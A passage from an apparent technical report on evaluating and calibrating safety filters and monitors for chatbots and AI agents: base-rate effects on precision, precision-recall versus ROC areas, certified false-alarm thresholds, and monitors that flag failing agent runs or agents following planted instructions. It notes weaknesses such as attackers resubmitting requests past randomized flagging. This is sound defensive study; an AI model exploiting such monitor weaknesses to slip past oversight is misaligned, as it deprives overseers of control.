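The best-known version of this argument in computer security concerns intrusion detection, which means searching system logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but with 70% detection, 58%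 of its alarms would be real.

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result Axelsson found surprising.

Limiting the number of false alarms per day doesn't solve the problem. At a hundred a day, with at most two real intrusions among them, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring them all. Studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such an experiment in computer security, so a 50% minimum for precision is plausible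 but borrowed from other fields.

Filter A can't reach 50% precision on its service at any threshold in the table of operating points. Its best precision is 5.2%, and it would need a base rate of at least 0.18% to reach 50%.

### When the base rate changes the better filter

If both filters run at the same false-alarm rate, the base rate never changes which one is better. A's $D/F$ at 1% is larger than B's, and multiplying both by the same odds keeps them in the same order. A catches more harm and has higher precision whether one request in two is harmful or one in a million. At a 5% false-alarm rate, B wins at every base rate for the same reason. (This assumes that only the amount of harm changes; new kinds of attack, or new kinds of harmless request, can change the detection and false-alarm rates themselves.)

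A precision floor, which is a minimum share of flags that must be correct, works differently. For a floor of $q$, the filter needs

$$\frac{D}{F}\ge\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

On the ROC chart, the acceptable points lie on or above a straight line from the bottom left corner, and the line gets steeper as harm gets rarer. Each filter does best where its curve meets the line, so the two filters have different false-alarm rates at their best points.

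| Base rate, with a 50% floor | Lowest acceptable $D/F$ | Best detection with A | Best detection with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | **63%**, at 0.64% false alarms | 30%, at 0.31% false alarms |
| 10% | 9 | 77%, at 8.5% false alarms | **90%**, at 10% false alarms |

The better filter switches from A to B at a base rate of about 5%, where the line passes through the point where the two curves cross. Even at a base rate of 10%, B is better only if the operator drops the 1% ceiling on false alarms. An operator who keeps both limits should choose A, because A is better at every false-alarm rate the ceiling allows.

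A precision floor applies to the average across all flags, so the last flags added can be correct less often than the floor requires. At a base rate of 1%, the floor allows A a false-alarm rate of 0.64%. Around that threshold, each extra catch brings about 12 more false alarms, so only about 7% of the last flags added are correct. The slope rule for minimising cost is based on those last flags, and it also gives stricter thresholds when harm is rarer.

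### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (recall), with one point for each threshold. Random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate. Many researchers recommend these curves over ROC curves for rare events, but others think this recommendation is based on a misunderstanding.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use simulated classifiers to argue for precision-recall curves. At one threshold, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flags 16% of the negatives. About 75% of its flags are correct when there are 1,000 negatives, but only about 25% are when there are 10,000. The point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader could easily miss the difference. Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same full ROC area, 0.8. One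 was clearly better among the highest scores, and the precision-recall curves showed which one.

A similar pattern appeared in real software that searches for microRNA genes. On a test with 819 real genes and 11,060 decoys, two programs had almost equal full ROC areas, 0.992 and 0.991. The program with the slightly lower ROC area was well ahead on area under the precision-recall curve, with 0.976 compared to 0.945.

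Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve hides no information, since anyone who has it and knows the base rate can calculate precision. They repeated the comparison of two classifiers that differ among the highest scores. The partial ROC area up to a 10% false-alarm rate distinguished them and stayed the same at every base rate. The precision-recall area changed with the base rate. Subtracting the score for random guessing, or dividing by it, didn't correct this, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

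The precision-recall area can rank the same two filters differently on different test sets, as it does with A and B. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns about this problem.

| Harmful share of the test set | Precision-recall area of A | Precision-recall area of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | **0.954** |
| 10% | **0.775** | 0.770 |
| 1% | **0.559** | 0.354 |
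| 0.01% | **0.031** | 0.008 |

A team that used a balanced test would choose B, even if it had switched to precision-recall areas precisely because harm is rare.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show what this area rewards:

$$\text{precision-recall area}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\text{flag rate}}\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over harmful items. Their formula for the full ROC area also averages over harmful items, but without the flag rate or the factor $(1-\pi)$. Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the filter flags few items. Suppose a harmless item ranks directly above a harmful one. Swapping the two raises the full ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more when they are near the top.

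McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of area should depend on the use, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms are expensive, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend the full ROC area where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, because a screening programme will use a low threshold. The second recommendation doesn't apply to a filter with a 1% ceiling. However harmful a miss is, the operator can't lower the threshold below what the ceiling allows, so the top of the ranking still matters most.

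They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it.

Their other objection to precision-recall area is about fairness. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, using it to choose model changes favoured the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, this made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Similarly, if a filter covers both common insults and rare weapons requests, a team using this measure could select the version that got better at catching insults.

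The precision-recall curve is easier to defend than the area under it. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends the curve when flags go to a person with limited time, and that reviewer needs to know how many flags will be real. But the test data must have the same base rate of harm as real use, or the results must be corrected for the difference. For choosing between filters A and B, the partial area under the ROC curve, up to the false-positive ceiling, also emphasizes high scores and doesn't depend on how many harmful examples the testers collected.

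### How much chatbot traffic is harmful

Published figures differ by a factor of almost a thousand, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the company's estimates per user. About 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (1.2 million of 800 million) send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These people are in distress, and most are presumably not misusing ChatGPT.

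*TWGuard* uses a dataset with 7.18% unsafe prompts and describes that as the natural share. But in the dataset's only source of real chatbot prompts, the confirmed share was 0.23%. Automatic screening flagged 930 of 21,012 prompts, and annotators confirmed 48 as unsafe. The true share may be higher, because the screening could have missed some. Most of the other unsafe examples came from a discussion board or a language model.

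The highest figures come from *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users chose to share. Detectors flagged toxic text from the user in 6.8% to 9.7% of these conversations, depending on the detector. Toxic text here includes plain rudeness, and the figures include the detectors' mistakes.

| What the figure counts | Share | Precision of A at 1% false alarms, if this were the base rate |
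|---|---|---|
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.66% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thinking | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 9.0% |
| Confirmed unsafe prompts to a Taiwanese chatbot | 0.23% | 13% |
| Shared conversations that a toxicity detector flagged | 6.8–9.7% | 83–88% |

None of these figures estimates how often people seek help with weapons, which is presumably much rarer. Public collections of chats may also differ from the conversations a company sees now. OpenAI warned about this when it tested whether old public chats could predict how often its recent models misbehave. It compared the predictions with samples of at least about 200,000 live conversations per model.

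### Reporting precision at several base rates

A developer who doesn't know the base rate can still measure detection and false alarms, then calculate precision for several plausible rates. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends this over building a test set with the same mix as live traffic. For A and B, a test set with that mix would need a million requests to include 100 harmful ones.

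Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, followed this approach in an October 2026 audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The audit covered six kinds of harm. Language models wrote the 2,332 test cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. About half the cases were harmful. Most of the others were harmless cases that closely resembled harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine warning, a friendly bet between adults, or a scam message rewritten without its request for money.

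The table gives the English results. Its last two columns are cautious lower bounds because Tuzhykov calculated them from the low end of the 95% interval for detection and the high end of the interval for false alarms.

| Harm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on the balanced test | Precision bound, 1% base rate | Precision bound, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 100% | 19.5% | 72.7% |
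| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% | 59.9% |

The three perfect scores are the least informative numbers here because each category had fewer than 120 harmless English cases. A filter that wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless cases could plausibly make no errors on a sample that small. At that pessimistic rate, only about one flag in five would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. If one message in 10,000 were fraudulent, as on the service with A and B, only about 0.24% of flags would be correct.

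The harmless test cases were harder to classify than ordinary messages, so false alarms may be less common in real use, but the system may also miss more harm. It caught 94% of the harmful cases that Claude wrote and 90% of Gemini's, but only 19 of 28 from Qwen, a model that Tuzhykov had held back as a check. It also caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. In the gambling category, the system's rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of harmful cases, although a threshold on its risk score could have caught them all without a false alarm on this test.

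The vendor engaged ImproveIT Solutions to arrange the audit, and ImproveIT Solutions paid for it. Tuzhykov writes that the vendor could correct factual errors but had no say over the analysis or conclusions.

### Learning from live traffic

A random sample of live requests gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate, but it requires a lot of labelling when harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a team that labels 10,000 requests will find one harmful request on average, and more than a third of the time it will find none.

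Labelling the flagged requests is much more efficient. At its 0.1% threshold, A flags 1,055 requests a day, 55 of them harmful. Reading one day's flags would show a precision of 5.2% without any assumption about the base rate. Dividing the 55 by the 55% detection rate from testing gives an estimate of 100 harmful requests a day, which is too low if real attackers are harder to catch than the test examples.

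The flag rate is useful even if nobody labels anything. It equals $\pi D+(1-\pi)F$, so

$$\text{flag rate}-F=\pi(D-F)$$

For any filter that does better than guessing, the right-hand side is positive and no larger than the base rate, so the flag rate is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, and a tight one when harm is rare. The Anthropic system that flagged 0.05% of live queries can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.05% of harmless queries, whatever the base rate was. If a tenth of the traffic were harmful, the bound would be loose, because A would flag 7.5% of all requests but only 1% of the harmless ones.

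A low flag rate doesn't show how well a filter detects harm, since a filter that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. When harm is rare, the flag rate also gives an unreliable estimate of the base rate. Suppose testing put filter A's false-alarm rate at 0.99% when it was really 1%. Subtracting the expected false alarms from the flag rate would then suggest a base rate of 0.025%, which is 2.5 times the true rate.

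### When low precision is acceptable

Harmless users notice how often the service refuses them, which depends on the filter's false-alarm rate, not its precision. A 1% false-alarm rate bothers them equally whether one request in 100 is harmful or one in 10,000. Low precision is therefore tolerable when a flag leads only to a refusal the user can get past by rephrasing, or to an answer from a weaker model. It matters even less when the flag sends the request to a stronger filter. About one in 150 of the requests that A flags at the ceiling is harmful, so the base rate of harm is far higher for the stronger filter than for A.

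Human reviewers see only flagged requests, so precision determines most of their workload. At two minutes a flag, reviewers using A at 1% read for about five hours to find each harmful request, compared with 38 minutes at 0.1%. Reviewers who find that almost every flag is wrong may also stop reading carefully, as Axelsson feared.

Closing an account or reporting someone to the police requires much higher precision, because each mistake seriously harms one person. Even at A's 0.1% threshold, about 95% of the flags would be wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same difficulty with computer break-ins, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times.

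Waiting can help because later requests may provide more evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and filter A, set at the 1% ceiling, flags two requests from the same user. If its errors on the two requests were independent, the chance that the user is malicious would rise from 0.66% after one flag to about 30% after two. In practice the errors are rarely independent. A toxicology student whose first question sets off the filter will probably set it off again with the next.

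## Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms under a limit

The operator of A and B wants to catch as much harm as possible while flagging at most 1% of harmless requests. In symbols, the task is to find the threshold $t$ that solves

$$\max_t D(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(t)\le\alpha$$

where $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $\alpha$ is the ceiling. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the ceiling. Finding it takes only harmless examples. The operator needs harmful ones only to learn how much the filter catches there.

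This is the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed in the 1930s for hypothesis tests. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) adapts the criterion to any classifier that scores each item. The method sets a threshold for an existing filter, so the operator still has to choose between A and B.

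### Common thresholds that ignore the ceiling

Many filters use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, describes this as common practice and often a poor choice. Two of the filters it tested, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate) at thresholds around 0.1. But 0.1 is no better as a default, because choosing a threshold by F1 also ignores the limit on false alarms, and F1 depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set.

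Most filter scores aren't accurate probabilities on live traffic. If they were, a threshold of 0.5 would flag only requests that were more likely harmful than not, and filter A would flag nothing, because its flags are correct at most 5.2% of the time. An operator can't reuse another model's threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when software should offer its user help. The threshold that met a 2% false-alarm limit varied more than threefold across them, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another's threshold.

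Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950, is a more careful choice. It is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For A, it peaks at 69 points, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For B, it peaks at 80 points, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those settings, A would stop about 50,000 harmless requests a day and B about 100,000.

The index goes wrong here because it gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. On this service, the first is one harmful request a day and the second is 9,999 harmless ones. Anyone who maximises the index is therefore treating one missed harmful request as equal to 9,999 false alarms, however serious they think the harm is, and that number would fall if harmful requests became more common.

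Another popular rule picks the point on the ROC curve nearest the top left corner, which represents a perfect filter. Among the settings in the table of operating points, it picks a false-alarm rate of 10% for both filters. Distance on the chart doesn't correspond to numbers of requests or to costs, and the rule doesn't include a limit on false alarms. An operator could restrict either rule to false-alarm rates of at most 1%, but each rule would then pick 1% for both filters.

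### Why the simple method overshoots about half the time

The obvious way to keep false alarms under a limit is to choose a threshold that meets the limit on a sample of harmless requests. Suppose the operator has a calibration set of 1,000 such requests, none of which the developers used to train the filter. The operator scores them with the filter and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. A 1% limit allows ten false alarms, so the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, and the filter flags anything strictly above it.

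The false-alarm rate on the calibration set is then exactly 1%, but the true rate on live traffic would be above 1% about 58% of the time. Only about ten high-scoring requests determine the threshold. If the sample happens to contain too few alarming-looking requests, the eleventh-highest score is too low and the filter flags too many requests. The opposite error is roughly as likely. A bigger sample makes the typical overshoot smaller, but the chance of some overshoot stays near one half.

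Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 items each. About half the items were in the class whose error rate was supposed to stay under 5%. The simple method kept the true rate under 5% on only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which here meant averaging the rates measured on five separate parts of the data, did no better.

Researchers still use the simple method. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of filters for AI agents, set a threshold from 192 legitimate replies and allowed at most three alerts among them, which keeps the measured false-alarm rate under 2%. If the threshold sits at the fourth-highest score, there is a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 2%. The rule was at least fixed before data collection, and it is still much better than using a threshold of 0.5 without checking it.

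### A threshold that holds with 95% confidence

The remedy is to allow fewer false alarms on the calibration set than the ceiling would. Suppose the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $n$ harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $r$ of the calibration examples belong to the top-scoring share $\alpha$ of all harmless requests. Each example has a chance $\alpha$ of belonging there, so

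$$\Pr(F>\alpha)\le\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

Tong and colleagues count ranks from the bottom, and Gao counts from the top and writes the sum as a beta distribution, but the rule is the same:

1. Choose the ceiling $\alpha$ and the acceptable chance of breaking it, $\delta$. Here they are 1% and 5%.
2. Score $n$ independent harmless examples that played no part in training.
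3. Work out the sum for $r$ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the largest $r$ for which it is at most $\delta$.
4. Set the threshold at the $r$-th highest score and flag only what scores strictly higher.
5. If the sum is already too large at $r$ = 1, set no threshold.

With 1,000 examples, the sum is 2.9% for the fifth-highest score and 6.6% for the sixth. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score, which flags four calibration examples instead of ten.

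The strictest threshold this rule can choose is the highest score in the set. It fails only if none of the $n$ examples came from the top share $\alpha$, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives the minimum size of the calibration set:

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-alarm ceiling | Fewest independent harmless examples, at 95% confidence |
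|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

For low ceilings, the minimum calibration set size is about three divided by the ceiling. A set of that size usually gives a threshold much stricter than necessary, which lowers the detection rate. The next table shows the effect on A and B, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might draw.

| Harmless examples | Threshold, for a 1% ceiling | Average true false-alarm rate | Average detection with A | Average detection with B |
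|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 51% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.50% | 61% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 65% | 48% |
| unlimited | exactly at the ceiling | 1% | 66% | 52% |

B loses more than A because its curve is steeper just below the ceiling. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, A catches 14 more harmful requests a day than B. With thresholds certified from 1,000 examples, A catches about 23 more a day.

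Small calibration sets are also much of the reason Gao's thresholds were conservative. The high-stakes benchmark had only 69 harmless calibration examples, so a 5% ceiling on false alarms required setting the threshold at the highest score among them, which gives a true false-alarm rate of 1.4% on average. The refusal benchmark had 372, so the threshold could be set at the twelfth-highest score, which gives an average of 3.2%.

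In another of Gao's tests, the rule could not set a threshold. The test used ST-WebAgentBench, in which an AI agent does tasks in a web-based customer-management program, and a monitor reads the model's activations before each action to predict whether the task will fail. The monitor's full area was 0.874, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless examples. A 5% ceiling on false alarms needs 59, and a 10% ceiling needs 29. With 23, the lowest ceiling anyone could certify is about 12%.

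Gao's rule therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate was zero, but Gao reported this as an abstention rather than a success. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have had a 31% chance of exceeding the 5% limit. An operator in this position can collect more examples, or accept a higher limit or less confidence.

Using a general-purpose bound takes far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes adding a safety margin of $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the rate chosen on the calibration set. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and certifying a 1% ceiling would take at least about 18,400 examples. The margin is wide because it covers every possible threshold at once, which would help an operator who wanted to try many thresholds on the same data but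 is unnecessary for setting just one.

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold, set once. A team that draws a fresh calibration set every month and certifies a new threshold at 95% each time has up to a 46% chance of exceeding the false-alarm limit at least once in a year. The same calculation applies to a service with separate thresholds for a dozen languages. The guarantee also assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration set, and one of Gao's certified thresholds failed because the two differed.

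### Controlling the average instead

An operator who can live with some overshoot can control the average false-alarm rate, which takes less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for any bounded measure of error that moves in only one direction as the threshold moves. For false alarms, it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

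where $k$ is the number of false alarms among the $n$ harmless calibration examples. The added 1 treats the next harmless request as if it were certain to be a false alarm. The rule works because a new request is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 1% limit on false alarms, the three methods differ by only a few examples, but their chances of exceeding the limit are very different.

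| Method | Calibration examples flagged | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Certified at 95% | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average in this guarantee is taken over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new item. An operator draws only one calibration set and runs the filter with the resulting threshold, and results vary from one set to another. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, software outlined growths in images of the gut, and the method had to keep the share of missed pixels to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, which means that many splits exceeded 10%.

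For a filter that only refuses requests, this may be good enough. With 1,000 examples, the actual false-alarm rate would usually fall between 0.5% and 1.7%, and few users would notice the difference. If the limit is a promise to customers, or if exceeding it would overwhelm the reviewers, the certified threshold is the better choice.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to text as a language model generates it. A second model, the verifier, rates the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating drops below a fixed threshold. A safe output counts as a false alarm if any of its steps triggers the monitor. The version that uses conformal risk control is called CRC Monitor.

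The team compared the simple monitors with e-valuator, a more elaborate method that learns from the whole history of ratings. In one set of tests, the monitors had to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. In the other tests, the monitors had to detect harmful replies. The simple monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets in every test. One version of e-valuator exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

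*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the work, gives approximate results for a false-alarm target of 20%. The last two columns show how much of the output had appeared, on average, when the monitor correctly raised an alarm.

| Test | Detection, CRC Monitor | Detection, e-valuator | Output before alarm, CRC Monitor | Output before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
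| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies, FineHarm dataset | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful replies, Anthropic red-team chats | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor did nearly as well as the elaborate method on three tests and much worse on the fourth. It raised alarms earlier on the red-team chats, but this may partly reflect which chats it caught, since the delay is measured only on those. The choice of verifier made the largest difference. On FineHarm, the team used one trained to judge unfinished text, while on the red-team chats they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter. Replacing the maths verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, cut detection from over 90% to around 50% at a target near 30%.

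These targets are far looser than the 1% ceiling for A and B, so the results are little help in judging which monitor would be better at that ceiling. Schirmer and colleagues also show that running the same calculation on harmful examples can guarantee a maximum miss rate, but the operator then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

### What counts as one false alarm

A ceiling means little until the operator says what it is a percentage of. If a filter has a false-alarm rate of $p$ at each check, and a harmless conversation goes through $m$ independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

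$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If checks are independent, a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks. A rate of 0.05% per message gives a 4.9% chance over 100 messages, so two published figures that differ by a factor of about 100 can describe the same filter. Real checks are rarely independent, and without independence we know only that the chance lies between $p$ and $mp$, where $p$ is the rate per check and $m$ is the number of checks. In the second example, that range is 0.05% to 5%.

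The alarm unit is the unit over which the operator counts false alarms, such as a message, a conversation, a task or a user. The 1% ceiling for A and B is per request. If errors were independent, a harmless user who sent 20 requests a day would have an 18% chance of at least one refusal each day. To limit that chance to 1%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05% per request. At that rate, A catches 27.5% of harmful requests and B catches 10%.

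Filters that check an answer as the chatbot writes it have the same difficulty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a small filter that rereads and scores the answer after every sentence and stops it if the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers, typically 7% of the way through, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. The developers chose 0.5 to stop harmful answers early, and say that a service with a strict limit on false alarms would need a different threshold.

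The cleanest solution is to calibrate on whole units. The operator takes the highest score from each harmless conversation, sorts those scores, and applies the same rule as before. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents, where the unit is a complete run of a task and a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. On a question-answering test with a false-alarm target of 40%, the shortcut of stopping any run whose estimated chance of success fell below 40% gave a false-alarm rate of 60%.

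Setting the threshold from the worst score in each successful run brought false alarms down to 12%, but detection was only 36%. The full method replaces each score with a running estimate of how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It reached 78% detection with 31% false alarms. The calibration rule made the false-alarm rate trustworthy in both cases, but the monitor only became useful when the running estimate raised detection.

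Calibrating on whole units requires a lot of data. A set of 5,000 messages from 50 conversations has only 50 independent examples, too few to certify even a 5% ceiling on false alarms per conversation. In the ST-WebAgentBench test, the final evaluation alone had 2,237 scored moments, but the independent units were task templates, and the calibration set had only 23 harmless templates.

A larger unit also forces a stricter threshold. In a test of whether agents would carry out planted instructions, Gao recalculated the results for different numbers of attempts per case. With false alarms limited to 5%, a monitor that used only the visible history detected 36% of the bad cases with one attempt and 5% with ten. The 36% figure is based on 14 bad cases, and Gao did this analysis after seeing the main results. Still, an operator whose agent retries failed tasks shouldn't rely on a figure for single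 attempts.

### Ties and filters that answer only yes or no

Sorting works well when every score is different, but some filters give many requests the same score. It then matters whether the filter flags scores equal to the threshold or only those above it. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 harmless calibration examples share the top score of 1.0. The five highest scores are then all 1.0, so the certified threshold is also 1.0. Flagging scores of 1.0 would stop about 3% of harmless requests, while flagging only higher scores would stop no requests, harmful or harmless.

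Gao's rule does not flag requests whose scores tie with the threshold. This keeps the guarantee valid when there are ties, but it can make the filter flag far too few requests. An operator could instead flag a random share of the tied requests, but attackers could then resubmit a flagged request until it gets through.

Filters that reason in writing before they answer can leave very little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested one that had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. ResponseGuard, which doesn't reason first, gave scores spread across the whole range, so an operator could adjust its threshold.

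A filter that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, so the operator can only test whether that point is acceptable. By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is under 1% requires no false alarms on 299 harmless examples, or at most one on 473. If the filter fails, the operator can look for a usable underlying score, such as the model's raw values for "safe" and "unsafe". Asking the filter several times and counting the votes also gives a score, but it is coarse and takes more compute.

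### Thresholds set by reviewers' time

Sometimes the limit is the number of flags that reviewers can read. Suppose the reviewers for A and B can read 1,000 flags a day, or 0.1% of the traffic. The operator can set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of recent requests exceed, without labelling any of them. A would then catch about 52 harmful requests a day and B about 20.

The number of flags varies from day to day, so a threshold that gives 1,000 on average would overload the reviewers on about half the days. If requests were independent, a threshold that gives about 950 on average would keep the count within 1,000 on roughly 95% of days. Real traffic comes in bursts, so the average would need to be lower still.

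The operator could also rank each day's requests and send the top 1,000 to the reviewers. This never overloads them, but it works badly in an attack. Suppose harmful requests jumped from 100 a day to 10,000 while total traffic stayed the same. The top 1,000 by A's scores would include about 850 harmful requests, and the other 9,150 would get through unread. With its threshold fixed at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, A would flag about 5,500 of the 10,000 harmful requests. That is more than the reviewers could read, but the service could still block them automatically.

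## How much data a fair comparison needs

The detection rates of filters A and B are exact only because the filters are invented. An operator has to estimate a real filter's rates from a test, and when the false alarm rate is near zero, even a large test gives imprecise estimates.

Suppose a test has 10,000 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. At a threshold fixed beforehand, a filter flags ten of the harmless requests and 110 of the harmful ones, so its measured false-alarm rate is 0.1% and its measured detection rate is 55%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Here it is about 0.05% to 0.18% for the false-alarm rate and about 48% to 62% for the detection rate. On a service with a million requests a day, that range of false-alarm rates means about 500 to 1,800 wrongly stopped requests daily.

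These are Wilson intervals, which Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend for low error rates. For a measured rate $\hat p$ among $n$ items, the limits are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The test has 10,000 harmless requests, but the upper limit is more than three times the lower one because only ten of them were flagged.

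### When the threshold comes from the same test

Many teams pick the threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms on the test itself and report the detection rate there. An unlucky sample of harmless requests then shifts the threshold, which shifts the detection rate too. If $D$ is the detection rate at false-alarm rate $F$, the variance of its estimate is roughly

$$\frac{D(1-D)}{n_{\text{harmful}}}+\left(\frac{dD}{dF}\right)^2\frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{harmless}}}$$

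The second term is the error from the threshold, and it grows with the square of the ROC curve's slope. For filter A and a test of this size, the two terms compare as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Standard error from the 200 harmful requests | Standard error from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 27.5% | 3.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 0.3% | 58.5% | 3.5 points | 1.0 point |
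| 0.75% | 64% | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |

At 0.05% the operator needs more harmless requests, and at the other two rates more harmful ones.

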